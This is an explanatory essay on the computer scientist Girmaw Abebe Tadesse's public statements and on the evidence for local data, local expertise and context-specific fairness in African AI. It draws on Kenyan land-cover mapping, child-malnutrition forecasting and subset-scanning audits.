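# Girmaw Abebe Tadesse's case for locally grounded AI governance and responsible AI in Africa

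## Who Tadesse is and what he has said in public

Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a computer scientist who leads the Africa team of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, a research group that builds AI tools for farming, health care and conservation. His work bears on AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, and in particular on what AI in African countries would need to serve the people who live there. One answer is local data, experts with local knowledge, a definition of fairness that suits the place, and African participation in the decisions.

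Tadesse has spent years on technical problems that make locally grounded AI governance attractive, but he has said much less about governance itself. Anyone citing him in support of it needs to distinguish between his own words, statements by groups he belonged to, and inferences from his research.

### Career

Tadesse trained in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. According to his Microsoft staff profile (*Girmaw Abebe Tadesse*), he took his doctorate at Queen Mary University of London through a European double-degree programme, working on software that recognises what people are doing from video recorded by cameras they wear. Then, as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, he worked with clinicians and hospitals in China and Vietnam and built systems to help doctors diagnose several diseases.

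He next worked at IBM Research Africa, where he moved from building models to checking them. He looked for systematic deviations, which are groups of cases where a dataset or a model departs from what one would expect. IBM called this kind of work "trustworthy AI", and his projects under that label included tests of generative models, analysis of public health surveys, and software that measures who appears in textbooks. At Microsoft he has gone back to building models. Two of his projects there are a land-cover map of one Kenyan county and a forecast of child malnutrition in Kenya. Tadesse, Ferguson and colleagues describe the forecast in *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning*.

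None of the posts on his profile was in government, law or regulation. He is well placed to explain why a model fails in a Kenyan county, but his background gives him no special authority on who should write Kenya's AI rules.

The Deep Learning Indaba, the annual pan-African gathering of machine learning researchers, lists Tadesse as "Girmaw Abebe". Rediet Abebe, who has also written on data in Africa, is a different person.

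### The concepts

Responsible AI means building and using AI so that it is fair, safe, accountable and useful to the people it affects. A system can have some of these qualities and lack others. A hunger forecast might be accurate on average but miss the same district every year, or be accurate everywhere but reach the relief agency too late to help.

Most of the systems Tadesse works on learn from examples that pair an input, such as a patch of a satellite photograph, with a label, such as "cropland", which is the answer the model should give. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, so mistakes and gaps in the labels end up in the model. Photographs are often cheap, but labelling them takes work because somebody has to look at each one and know what is growing there. Local data here means data that people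 collect in the place where a model will be used and label with knowledge of that place.

The technical reason for wanting local data is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, which usually lowers its accuracy. The training examples follow a probability distribution P(x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label, and the cases the model is used on follow another distribution, Q(x, y). A low error rate on P is a good guide to the error rate on Q only if the two distributions are close.

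The two distributions can differ because the inputs look different, so that P(x) ≠ Q(x). A model that learned from large rectangular fields may do badly on small plots scattered among trees. They can also differ because the same input calls for a different answer, so that P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). Tadesse, Robinson and colleagues (2024) mention in their land-cover study, *Local vs. Global*, that a field can look like bare ground before planting and like grass or shrub soon after. This could produce the second kind of difference, since a picture of bare earth may well mean "cropland" in one month or region and plain bare ground in another.

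More photographs from Kenya would show that Kenyan fields look different, but someone who knows the fields would have to label them to show that the right answers had changed too. The argument for local data therefore leads to an argument for local expertise, and the two are harder to separate than a list of four claims suggests.

A fairness definition is a stated rule for which groups to compare, on which outcome, and how much difference between them is acceptable. Suppose a health ministry uses a model to warn of surges in malnutrition. One possible rule is that, for any two counties a and b, the share of real surges that the model misses may differ by at most five percentage points:

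|miss(a) − miss(b)| ≤ 0.05

Whoever wrote this rule chose counties rather than, for instance, herding and farming families. They also chose missed surges rather than false alarms, and five points rather than two. None of these choices follows from arithmetic. Context-specific fairness is the view that people should make such choices for the society where the system runs, instead of copying them from elsewhere.

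### The public record, 2021 to 2026

The earliest item, and the longest statement under Tadesse's name alone, is a set of slides. In August 2021 IBM Research gave two free online seminars on AI, which the University of Nairobi (2021) advertised to academics, students and developers. Tadesse's slides for the first seminar, *Representation Analysis in Academic Materials* (2021), begin with a diagram that runs from "questionable data" through a model to "questionable inference". As remedies for a model, he listed detecting the problem automatically and then retraining or correcting. In another diagram, headed "Biased domain-experts?", he put question marks after both detection and correction.

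His example was dermatology, where textbooks show too little dark skin and the doctors who learn from them may diagnose darker-skinned patients late. On his last slide he concluded "Data-centric - the way forward!" and credited a play on "big data" and "good data" to the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Data-centric AI means trying to improve a system more by improving the examples it learns from than by changing the model's design. The slides contain nothing about regulation or about Africa in particular, and the news stories he linked to come from American outlets.

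In 2022 he, Weixin Liang, James Zou and four others published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on creating data for trustworthy AI. Little record survives of his appearances after that. Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Postdoc Georgina Curto chairs IJCAI AI for Good Symposium* (2023) names him as a panellist in Johannesburg in December 2023 and lists the topics of discussion, but quotes only the chair. (IJCAI is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.) For 2024, the speaker list of Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference series, includes his biography, and the Indaba lists him as a tutorial speaker without giving the tutorial's title. In September 2024 he also helped to organise a second symposium, in Dakar, for which IJCAI (2024) published the organisers' abstract and the programme.

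He was first quoted in the press the same month, in Microsoft's *Curbing malnutrition with AI* (2024), which misspells his middle name as "Abede". He said that the malnutrition dashboard would let aid organisations make "evidence-based and timely interventions". *Local vs. Global* followed at the end of the year. He is its first and corresponding author, with nine co-authors, and it is the most substantial written source for his views on local data.

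#### The Nairobi seminar

In April 2025 Microsoft Research Africa and the AI for Good team held a three-hour seminar in Nairobi. Microsoft's *AI for Africa's Future* (2025) lists the full programme. Jacki O'Neill, who directs Microsoft Research Africa, opened with remarks on building "globally equitable" generative AI. John Wamburu's keynote covered a Google dataset of more than 1.8 billion buildings that software detected in satellite images, and its uses in planning electricity supply and surveys. Jacqueline Wang'ombe of Digital Green described Farmer.Chat, which gives farmers advice using a mix of large and small language models to keep costs down. Wycliffe Waweru of Population Services International described a chatbot for people living with HIV.

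Tadesse moderated the closing panel, whose members were Skyler Speakman of IBM, Ignatius Ezeani of Lancaster University and Microsoft Research Africa, Stephen Obonyo of Jaca​randa Health, Jude Mwenda Ntabathia of Fastagger and William Ogallo of Google. Microsoft's account doesn't include anything he or the panel said. Even a full transcript might not show much of his own thinking, since a moderator's job is to draw out other people's opinions. Every speaker came from a company, a university or a non-profit, and the programme lists nobody from a ministry or a regulator. The talks were about making AI products work for African users, which is part of responsible AI but a fairly small part of governance.

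#### The press quotations of 2025

Tadesse next spoke publicly a few weeks later, again about malnutrition. Dawson (2025), in *New Study Shows AI Can Predict Child Malnutrition, Support Prevention Efforts*, quoted him as saying that the project mattered because Africa faces major food insecurity, which climate change is making worse. In June, Amref Health Africa (2025), a health non-profit and project partner, republished a Microsoft article that also quoted him. He said that Kenya's health ministry holds so much data that it is "almost impossible to ingest it manually", and that the model would give decision makers "insights early". He added that because more than 80 other countries collect similar clinical records, the tool "could be calibrated to address different and future humanitarian crises".

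All of these remarks promote a single project and appear in articles by the organisations that were running it. The remarks are about usefulness, and he does not mention fairness or accountability in any of them.

In August 2025 he was an organiser and panellist at a third symposium, in Kigali. IJCAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gives its abstract and programme. Centring Data in African AI's *Speakers* includes his biography for a workshop on data the same year.

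#### The Macau keynote

The talk that sounds most relevant is also the least documented. The Macau institute of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm, held a conference on 24 October 2025 on the theme "AI for Humanity: Building an Equitable Digital Future". United Nations University's *UNU Macau Welcomes Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as Keynote Speaker* (2025) announced him in advance. The event listing, United Nations University's *Keynote Speech* (2025), places him in the main auditorium with the title "Problem-driven and Data-centric AI for Societal Impact". Its biography credits him with more than 20 US patents and with partners in governments, non-profits, universities and start-ups. The listing has no abstract, recording or transcript.

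The institute's report after the event, United Nations University's *AI for Humanity* (2025), does not supply the missing information. It records over 500 participants from more than 30 countries, 30 parallel sessions and five keynotes, but names only three keynote speakers: Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, Simon See of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University. It summarises their message as a need for global cooperation and collaboration across disciplines on AI governance. Tadesse is not one of the three, so it would be wrong to attribute that message to him.

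That leaves the title, which is some evidence of his interests. He ended on the word "data-centric" in 2021, and he and his co-authors use it for their own method in *Local vs. Global*, so his interest in data has been steady for at least four years. "Problem-driven" presumably means starting from a problem that a partner already has, rather than looking for a use for a technique. Both phrases describe how to run a project, not who should set the rules for AI or what fairness requires. The word "equitable" comes from the conference theme, which the organisers chose. He may well have talked about governance in Macau, but the announcement, the listing and the report do not show that he did.

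Microsoft published a programme for a seminar on 30 April 2026 about language and voice systems for Africa. The programme comes from Tadesse's lab and Microsoft Research Africa but does not name him.

### The four claims, graded

The claim about local data is the best documented, and Tadesse has made it himself. In his 2021 slides, he makes the general point that poor data leads to poor conclusions. He and his colleagues apply this to Africa in a paper on land-cover maps. They write that global maps perform worse there, "partly due to the lack of representative training data", and that their own results show "the importance of developing local models". Their evidence comes from a single Kenyan county. His remark about calibrating the malnutrition tool for other crises suggests he thinks a method can be used in different countries if it is given each country's own records, which is a milder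 position than the slogan "local data" might imply.

Tadesse and colleagues have also made a narrower claim about local expertise in writing. They say that working with partners, including the Kenya Space Agency, "enhances the trustworthiness of the developed product" and makes it more likely to be used. That is plausible, but they offer it as a comment on how the project went, and they did not test it by building a second map without Kenyan partners and comparing the two. The claim also conflicts slightly with the 2021 slide about biased experts. A Nairobi dermatologist who learned from textbooks that mostly show light skin has local knowledge but may still share the textbooks' bias. If Tadesse was right to worry about this, being local is not enough to make an expert reliable.

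The fairness claim has the weakest support. Tadesse does not say in any of the statements above how anyone should choose the groups or outcomes in a fairness definition, or that the choice should vary between societies. The closest thing is a post by the team behind a later version of the dermatology work, *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED)*. Doctors call a rare disease a "zebra", and the team describe this as a "West-centric" analogy that is backwards in Kenya, "where some of us live". They made this statement as a group, with no individual's name on it, and were criticising a figure of speech. They also propose that professional bodies set a minimum share of dark-skin images for textbooks, which amounts to a fairness definition, but they do not say whether the minimum should differ between countries. At most, Tadesse's research implies some sympathy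 for context-specific fairness, which other writers argue for explicitly.

Groups that Tadesse belonged to have argued for participation more than once. He was one of four organisers of the Kigali symposium, whose abstract has international guests "sit as equals with Indaba participants" and criticises conferences and journals as unsuited to African researchers. He presumably agrees with the event's broad aims, though he may not have written the abstract or hold every view in it. The participation that IJCAI describes is also participation in research. Somebody could want African scientists on conference panels without having any view about whether they should have a say in what governments and companies may do with AI. His own practice comes slightly nearer to shared decisions, since the Kenya Space Agency picked the county for the land-cover study and the county government took part throughout.

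## Why local data and local expertise matter: the evidence from Kenya

The case for local data is that few of the places models learn from are in Africa, so distribution shift makes them less accurate there, and that labels and checks from people who know the area should recover some of the lost accuracy. Any part of this argument could be wrong. For instance, a model might learn something general enough to work anywhere, or the local labels might be too few or too carelessly made to help.

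The claim about thin data coverage is the easiest to accept. The World Bank fact sheet *Harnessing AI for agricultural transformation* states that most agricultural data and AI models serve high-income regions and underrepresent crops, soils and practices elsewhere. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, met this problem twice when predicting African maize harvests from satellite data. IBM and NASA had trained one of the models, Prithvi, on satellite images of the continental United States. Nigeria had so few harvest records tied to exact fields that Adjei had to use figures for whole administrative areas.

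Sometimes the gap stops a project altogether. *Western AI Models "Fail Spectacularly" in Farms and Forests Abroad* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, describes the scientist Catherine Nakalembe's attempt to map crops in western Kenya. She had plenty of satellite images but lacked labels, and AI could not pick out the local crops. So she fixed cameras to the helmets of dozens of volunteers, who collected more than five million pictures in two weeks. She then trained software on these pictures to recognise maize, beans and cassava. Her case shows that a model can fail in Kenya, but a controlled comparison is needed to measure how much worse a global model does there and how much local labels help.

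### The maps of Murang'a

In *Local vs. Global*, Tadesse and colleagues made such a comparison for Murang'a, a Kenyan county known for its farming. They trained a "teacher" model on detailed images that people had labelled, in which each pixel covers a square about 33 centimetres across. They trained a "student" model on free public images with pixels 10 metres across, using both labelled examples and labels produced by the teacher. The teacher's labels are called "weak" because they contain its mistakes, but they cost almost nothing once the teacher exists. Using the student saves money because detailed images are expensive and the trained student can make maps without them.

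The team compared their maps with existing global land-cover maps on two standard scores. For a class such as cropland, let TP be the number of pixels that a map correctly marks as cropland, FP the number it marks wrongly, and FN the number of cropland pixels it misses. The F1 score and intersection over union (IoU) are then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose an area has 100 pixels of cropland, and a map marks 80 pixels as cropland, 60 of them correctly. Then TP is 60, FP is 20 and FN is 40, which gives an F1 of 0.67 and an IoU of 0.50. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

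The local models beat the best global map by 0.14 in F1 and 0.21 in IoU. The journal version, *Enhancing Food Security With High-Quality Land-Use and Land-Cover Maps* (2025), reports the same figures. The team also found that the global maps were inconsistent with one another, so a planner's picture of the county would depend on which map they used.

The gains probably overstate the local models' advantage, because they were measured on a set of examples that includes the labels those models trained on. Models usually do better on examples they have already seen, and the global maps had no such advantage. The team also used a separate, external set covering only buildings and crops, and those results are a better guide to how the maps would perform in new areas.

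Some of the paper's IoU values are higher than the corresponding F1 scores, which is impossible for any single class because IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1). The team may have averaged the two scores over the classes in different ways, but without an explanation, IoU gains reported to two decimal places deserve some caution.

Another difficulty is that the local system had more than local labels. It also had much sharper images to learn from and a training method designed for the task. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training the same models on the same images with labels from somewhere else. The comparison makes it likely that a purpose-built map of Murang'a is better than a global one, which is useful for the county's government to know, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from local labels.

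Local expertise is even harder to assess. The labels came from unnamed "domain experts", and it is unclear whether they knew Murang'a or only had experience with satellite images. Three of the ten authors worked at the Kenya Space Agency, so the team did include Kenyan expertise.

Tadesse and colleagues did not test their finished model in a second county. Kenya has 47 counties, and what grows in Murang'a is a poor guide to what grows in the dry north. If every county needs its own labels and detailed images, the approach quickly becomes expensive, and a cheaper global model may be the better choice even if it is somewhat less accurate.

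### Could a large pretrained model do the job instead?

The most serious challenge to local models comes from large pretrained ones, often called foundation models. Such a model processes a huge archive of satellite data and learns to summarise any patch of ground as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, uses 64 numbers. Someone who wants a crop map then needs only a small classifier to turn those numbers into crop names. If the numbers meant the same thing everywhere, a classifier trained in Illinois would work in Kenya and there would be little need for Kenyan labels.

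So far, AlphaEarth's embeddings do not seem to transfer well between regions. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on farms in five American counties and tested them on farms in northern India. The average F1 across crops was 0.326 with the embeddings and 0.493 with a much older method, which describes the timing and strength of each field's seasonal growth as a simple wave. Neither score is good, but the older method did better in India even though AlphaEarth was far better at telling similar crops apart within the United States. AlphaEarth's embeddings seem to capture much that is specific to American farming. The American fields in the study covered at least five hectares each, while half of the Indian ones covered less than 0.15.

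Adjei tested models on 6,404 observations of maize yield, the harvest per hectare, from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. The test used R², the share of the variation in yields that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than always guessing the average of the test cases scores below 0. When Adjei pooled the five countries and held back a random fifth of the observations at a time, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.30. When the models trained on four countries and predicted yields in the remaining one, every score was negative. Prithvi's embeddings gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary satellite measurements.

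The models had little accuracy to lose when they were tested on a new country. Average yields ranged from 1,256 kilograms per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. The averages and spreads that Adjei lists imply that a forecaster who knew only which country a field was in, and always guessed that country's average, would score about 0.27 on the pooled test. The best model scored 0.30. So the models had learned rather little about individual fields, even in the countries they were trained on, and in a new country they mainly lacked information about its typical yield.

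Adjei reaches a similar diagnosis, calling the shift in yields between countries "a data problem". If that is right, a fairly small amount of local data could fix much of it, because estimating a national average takes far fewer records than learning to predict the yield of every field. The test also put Prithvi at a disadvantage, because the model was designed for sequences of images, while Adjei gave it one image per growing season and did not retrain it for the task.

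Pretrained models seem to perform much better when the classifier built on them is trained on data from the place where it will be used. In American tests of yield prediction and tillage mapping, *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) found AlphaEarth competitive with purpose-built models "when trained on local data". *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEarth, another pretrained model called TESSERA and existing methods on small farms. TESSERA did best overall, and in one test on data from a different period than the training data, its accuracy was 28% higher than the next best method's. According to the literature review in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), large models outperform traditional machine learning mainly when labels are scarce, as they usually are in African countries.

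They also weaken the objection about cost. In *National-Scale Crop Type Mapping in Morocco Using Google AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings*, Elbarz, Bourriz and colleagues (2026) mapped all of Morocco in about five hours, most of it spent fetching the embeddings from the cloud. The map is coarse, with only winter cereals, tree crops and "other crops", but four of the paper's five authors list a laboratory in Rabat as their first affiliation, and nobody there had to process raw satellite images or train a large model.

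So the objection succeeds against part of Tadesse's position. *Local vs. Global* argued for developing local models, but by late 2026 most counties and ministries seem to have little reason to build one from scratch when they could train a small classifier on existing embeddings. The case for local labels is stronger. Most of the pretrained models that did well had examples from the region they were mapping, and the ones that did badly were used in new regions. A better pretrained model could change this, and the tests above cover only a few crops and countries. For now, pretraining reduces the number of local labels that a good map needs, and it would be sensible for a ministry to spend the savings on collecting better ones.

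### Forecasting child malnutrition

The malnutrition project is a different sort of test, because the local data already existed. For over a decade, Kenya's health ministry has collected monthly reports from clinics through DHIS2, an open-source system for health records. Tadesse and colleagues combined reports on children under five from 17,324 health facilities, covering January 2019 to February 2024, with a NASA satellite measure of how fast plants are growing, a rough sign of crop conditions. They forecast the rate of acute malnutrition in each of 320 sub-counties one, three and six months ahead, placing it in one of five bands that range from under 3% of the children seen at clinics to 30% or more.

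The baseline was an average of recent malnutrition rates, which is close to what the ministry does now. The best model used gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The main score was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a given band, AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case inside the band than to one outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

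| AUC | Baseline, one month | Model, one month | Baseline, six months | Model, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all five bands | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Malnutrition of 10% to 15% | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Malnutrition of 30% or more | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The model helps least where malnutrition is worst. Sub-counties with extreme rates have usually had them for a while, so a simple average already identifies them. The model's large gains over the average are in the middle band, and the team note that the average does especially badly in parts of western and central Kenya, where rates are lower and fluctuate more. An aid agency that already knows to send food to Turkana, the county with the highest rate, will learn less from the model than one trying to detect a rise in malnutrition in a place that is usually fine.

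AUC is easy to mistake for accuracy. Ferguson and Dilkina, two of the paper's authors, wrote in Gavi's *Child malnutrition in Kenya* that the model forecasts malnutrition a month ahead "with 89% accuracy", but that figure is the AUC. The model picked the right band in only 69% to 72% of cases, though that is respectable for five bands.

Perhaps the most interesting result is that malnutrition rates from the previous three months were enough by themselves to score 0.89 when forecasting one month ahead. Adding other clinic records, such as those on diarrhoea treatment and low birth weight, did not improve the score. The satellite measure alone scored 0.77 at both one and six months, and the team suggest that it could extend forecasts to areas with poor health records. However, they split their data by date, so the sub-counties in the test had also been in the training data. The test therefore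 doesn't show whether the satellite model would work in a district it had not been trained on, which is where Adjei's yield models failed.

#### The children who never reach a clinic

Clinic records leave out children whose families cannot afford the visit or prefer another kind of care. Tadesse and colleagues list this first among their limitations. They also could not tell whether a zero meant that a clinic had seen no malnourished children or had failed to report. The records were not broken down by sex, so the researchers could not check whether forecasts were worse for girls or boys.

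The team checked the forecasts against the same clinic records, so the forecasting scores cannot measure how much the children missing from those records matter. A model could predict next month's clinic figures perfectly and still miss hunger in a district where the hungriest children stay at home. Household surveys are a better check because the surveyors go to the children, but each survey costs roughly $10,000 to $40,000.

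Checchi, AbuKoura and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the burden of acute malnutrition in drought-prone regions of Kenya*, did use such surveys, covering 44,218 children in northern Kenya between 2015 and 2019. They tried to estimate survey results from rainfall, food prices, disease, violence and admissions for malnutrition treatment. Their best model for overall acute malnutrition came within five percentage points of the survey in 48 of 67 cases and identified 17 of the 23 cases in which at least a fifth of children were malnourished. They concluded none of their models performed compellingly well. Some of the clinic-system indicators they wanted were unavailable or inconsistently reported.

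Checchi and colleagues did not test Tadesse's model. They used different inputs and an earlier period, and they estimated current malnutrition instead of forecasting it. Their results still suggest that a model with an AUC of 0.89 against clinic records would perform less well against a household survey. But treatment admissions were among the predictors most strongly associated with the survey results, so health records evidently contain information about the wider population even though they miss part of it.

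#### What Kenyans contributed, and what has changed

Kenyan health workers supplied the monthly reports that the model learned from. A Kenyan research ethics committee at Amref Health Africa approved the study, and staff of Amref and of the ministry's Division of Nutrition and Dietetics co-wrote the paper. The published results do not show whether their judgement made the forecasts more accurate. It may matter more for the dashboard that is supposed to deliver the forecasts, which the team say they are designing with the ministry.

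Health workers mostly describe what they expect from the tool. In the Amref Health Africa article, Martin Nyawami, a nursing officer at a dispensary in Kinango, said that AI could help him plan and "get the right resources to save lives". Amref staff expected to analyse the data monthly instead of twice a year. Ferguson and Dilkina called the dashboard a prototype and said that they were tracking the effects of the work and that partners would need more capacity to manage and update the model. None of these accounts describes a case in which a forecast changed a food delivery or a staff posting.

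Amref's plan for measuring its own impact is also unlikely to work as described. It wants to treat the forecast as the level of malnutrition to expect without Amref, and to count any improvement on the forecast as its own effect. But the model was trained on data from years when Amref was already working in Kenya, so its forecasts already reflect the effects of Amref's usual work. If the model overestimated malnutrition, the error would also look like Amref's success.

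Kenya's government has gone further in adopting a different tool. *Machine learning forecasts of child malnutrition integrated into Kenya's drought early warning* (2026), published in April by the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI), reports that the country's National Drought Management Authority has adopted forecasts first developed at the University of California, Berkeley, with researchers at Cornell. The tool is trained on the authority's monthly measurements of young children's upper arms, combined with data on weather, conflict and food prices. In *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* (2025), the researchers tested whether frequent new measurements of malnutrition would improve such forecasts. According to ILRI, their method substantially outperformed earlier ones. This fits the finding in Tadesse's project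 that recent malnutrition rates were the strongest predictor.

The drought authority now runs and updates the tool without outside help, and officials, UN agencies and charities use it in their joint meetings on food security. This is better evidence for local expertise than anything in the Murang'a study, because the people who collect the measurements also operate the model and attend the meetings where others discuss its forecasts. It does not yet show that a forecast has changed an intervention. In April 2026 the partners were only exploring how a forecast might trigger early aid, with pilots planned in Isiolo, Tana River and Marsabit.

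## Choosing fairness definitions that fit the setting

Even if Kenya's clinic records had separated girls from boys, Tadesse's malnutrition team would still have had to decide whether sex was the right comparison for their forecasts. In northern Kenya the bigger gap might be between herding and farming families, or between children who live near a clinic and those who live a day's walk away. Several researchers argue that the usual ways of auditing AI for fairness are poorly suited to making this choice outside the West, because their designers had American groups, laws and records in mind.

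### The case against imported definitions

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues made an influential version of this argument about India in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). They interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts with long experience of marginalised communities or social justice work. They call conventional fairness research "West-centric" in its subgroups, values and methods. Most audits compare races and genders, the two divisions that dominate American debate, and overlook caste and religion.

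The interviewees also doubted the assumption behind most fairness statistics that each record describes one person. Indian women often borrow phones, and a male head of household may answer a survey on a woman's behalf. Indirect signs of wealth can mislead too. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that in the countryside its owner is the richest person in town.

The critique extends to the formulas. Demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires members of different groups to have the same chance of selection:

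P(selected | group a) = P(selected | group b)

India's constitution provides for "reservations", which are quotas for groups such as Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. A quota fixes a group's share of the people selected, P(group a | selected), whereas demographic parity requires every group to have the same success rate, P(selected | group a). Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, 200 of them belong to a group with 30 reserved places, and exactly 30 of the 200 get in. Their success rate is 15%, against 8.75% for everyone else. This result meets the quota but fails demographic parity, so an auditor who knew only demographic parity would report a deliberate remedy as a bias.

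In *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues made a similar case about health care in Africa. From a literature review, they listed "axes of disparities", the properties along which an AI system might work worse for some people. Some describe whole countries, such as colonial history, national income and official language. Others describe individuals, such as ethnicity, religion, mother tongue, literacy and rural or urban residence. The list also includes race, but most Africans are more likely to identify by nationality and ethnicity. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues had warned in a 2023 workshop paper, *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, that a model which works equally well across races in the United States may not do so elsewhere, because the causes of the disparities may differ.

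To test the list, the team asked people whether an AI health tool would perform differently along each axis. A survey firm questioned 672 members of the public in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda. The team also surveyed 50 or 57 experts and interviewed 28 or 30 of them (the paper contains both sets of numbers). For every axis, at least half of the experts thought a difference was very or extremely likely, and they ranked literacy, national income, language, rural or urban residence and race highest. The public worried less, with between 18% and 36%, depending on the axis, expecting a tool to work better or worse for them than for others. The two groups differed more on colonialism. Of the interviewed experts, 57% said that it affects how AI works in former colonies, while only 9% of the public saw a definite link and 55% saw none.

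These are opinions about how AI might behave. Neither this team nor Sambasivan's measured a model's error rates by ethnicity, language or caste, so both papers give good reasons to look for gaps between groups but don't show how large they are. The African survey was also in English and open only to people with a secondary education, which excluded many of the people the authors consider most at risk.

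According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment, many Kenyans show they are reliable borrowers by paying regularly into a chama, an informal savings and lending group. The essay's author had not come across any AI credit-scoring tool in sub-Saharan Africa that could account for this. A tool that leaves out these payments might treat men and women identically and still be unfair to chama members, and an audit by sex would not reveal this.

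Tadesse has not endorsed this critique in any documented statement. His own work on fairness mostly uses the familiar categories of race and skin colour, but he contributes a method that can find groups missing from an American checklist or a local one.

### Finding subgroups that nobody named

Subset scanning searches combinations of attributes for the subgroup whose outcomes differ most from what is expected. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, adapted it to audit AI models. Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues at IBM Research Africa (2022) used a simpler version in *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups* and worked on speeding up the search.

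To audit a model's errors, one starts with a table that has a row for each person. The columns hold attributes such as age band, district and livelihood. Another column holds y, which is 1 if the model made an error about that person and 0 if it did not, and a last one holds p, the expected probability of an error. A subgroup S is any combination of attribute values, such as girls under two in either of two districts. Its score is:

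score(S) = max over q of Σ [y log q − log(1 − p + qp)]

The sum runs over everyone in S, and the logarithms are natural. The number q multiplies the expected odds of an error, which changes the probability of an error from p to qp / (1 − p + qp). A q above 1 means more errors than expected. The score is the logarithm of how many times as likely the observed errors are under the new probabilities as under the old ones.

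This formula comes from Zhang and Neill, who mainly applied it to outcomes that a model predicts, using the model's predictions as p. Tadesse and colleagues instead gave every row the same p, the dataset's average.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 children for malnutrition and makes 200 errors, 100 among the 500 girls and 100 among the 500 boys. An audit by sex finds an error rate of 20% for both and passes the model. But 100 of the children come from herding families, and the model was wrong about 40 of them, where a rate of 20% would give 20 errors. The best q is the observed odds of an error, 40/60, divided by the expected odds, 20/80, or about 2.67. The score is then:

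40 log 2.67 − 100 log 1.33 ≈ 39.23 − 28.77 ≈ 10.5

Girls as a group score 0, and so do boys.

The search is hard because there are so many possible subgroups. Four attributes with five values each already give about a million. The scan avoids testing them all by taking one attribute at a time, finding the best set of values for it while the others stay fixed, and repeating until the score stops rising. Each step is quick because a mathematical property of the score lets the scan order the attribute's values so that it needs to check only a few sets. Restarting from random subgroups reduces the risk of settling on one that scores higher than similar subgroups but is not the best overall.

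A search this wide will always find a subgroup that stands out, even if only by chance. If the true error rate for children who herd were 20%, a group of 100 would have 40 or more errors by chance only about four times in a million. But a scan of a million subgroups of that size would find about four such results on average. The auditor therefore simulates many datasets in which p is correct for everybody, scans each one and records its highest score. The herding result is convincing only if its score of 10.5 is higher than nearly all of those.

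Tadesse and colleagues tried their version on 19,658 intensive care patients in an American dataset, of whom 17.2% died within 28 days. The scan found a group of about 3,100 patients whose odds of dying were almost four times those of the rest. *Sub-population Identification of Multimorbidity in Sub-saharan African Populations* (Oshingbesan, Kamp and colleagues, 2025), which Tadesse co-wrote, later applied the approach to surveys from Nairobi and from Agincourt in South Africa. It looked for groups in which unusually many or few people had several diseases at once. Both studies looked for patterns of illness rather than auditing an AI system.

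In the 2022 paper, Tadesse and colleagues say that discovery methods should be "less reliant on humans to pose the questions", because people pass on their biases. This is in tension with context-specific fairness, whose supporters want local people to pose the questions. But somebody still has to choose which attributes to scan, and that choice affected the paper's results. When the team scanned the intensive care data with the ten highest-ranked attributes instead of all 41, they got a rather different group. Only 34% of the patients in either group were in both. With 20 attributes, the figure was 93%.

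It would be sensible for local people to choose the attributes and for the scan to search combinations they would not think of. The method in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) partly does this, since its user names a protected class and the scan then looks for the worst-affected subgroup within it.

### Counting skin tones in textbooks

Tadesse and his colleagues chose the groups in advance for their study of medical textbooks, *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* (Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues, 2023). They wrote software to count how often textbooks show dark skin. Earlier researchers had counted by hand, which took over 100 hours for these textbooks.

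The software extracts the images from a textbook file and discards those that show no skin. It then masks clothes and background, and a neural network sorts the remaining skin into light or dark. The team tested it on four standard textbooks: Rook's Textbook of Dermatology, Bolognia's Dermatology, Fitzpatrick's Color Atlas and Fitzpatrick's Dermatology. Brown and black skin appeared in 10.5% of the skin images. The share was about 6% in Rook's and 12% in Fitzpatrick's Dermatology, according to the team's hand labels.

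The masking step was fairly crude. On a small test set, the software's masks had an average overlap of 0.51 (out of 1) with a dermatologist's. The final step, telling dark skin from light, did better, with an AUC of 0.87, and the estimated shares were close to the hand counts. The finding is secure because people had already reached it by looking at the books.

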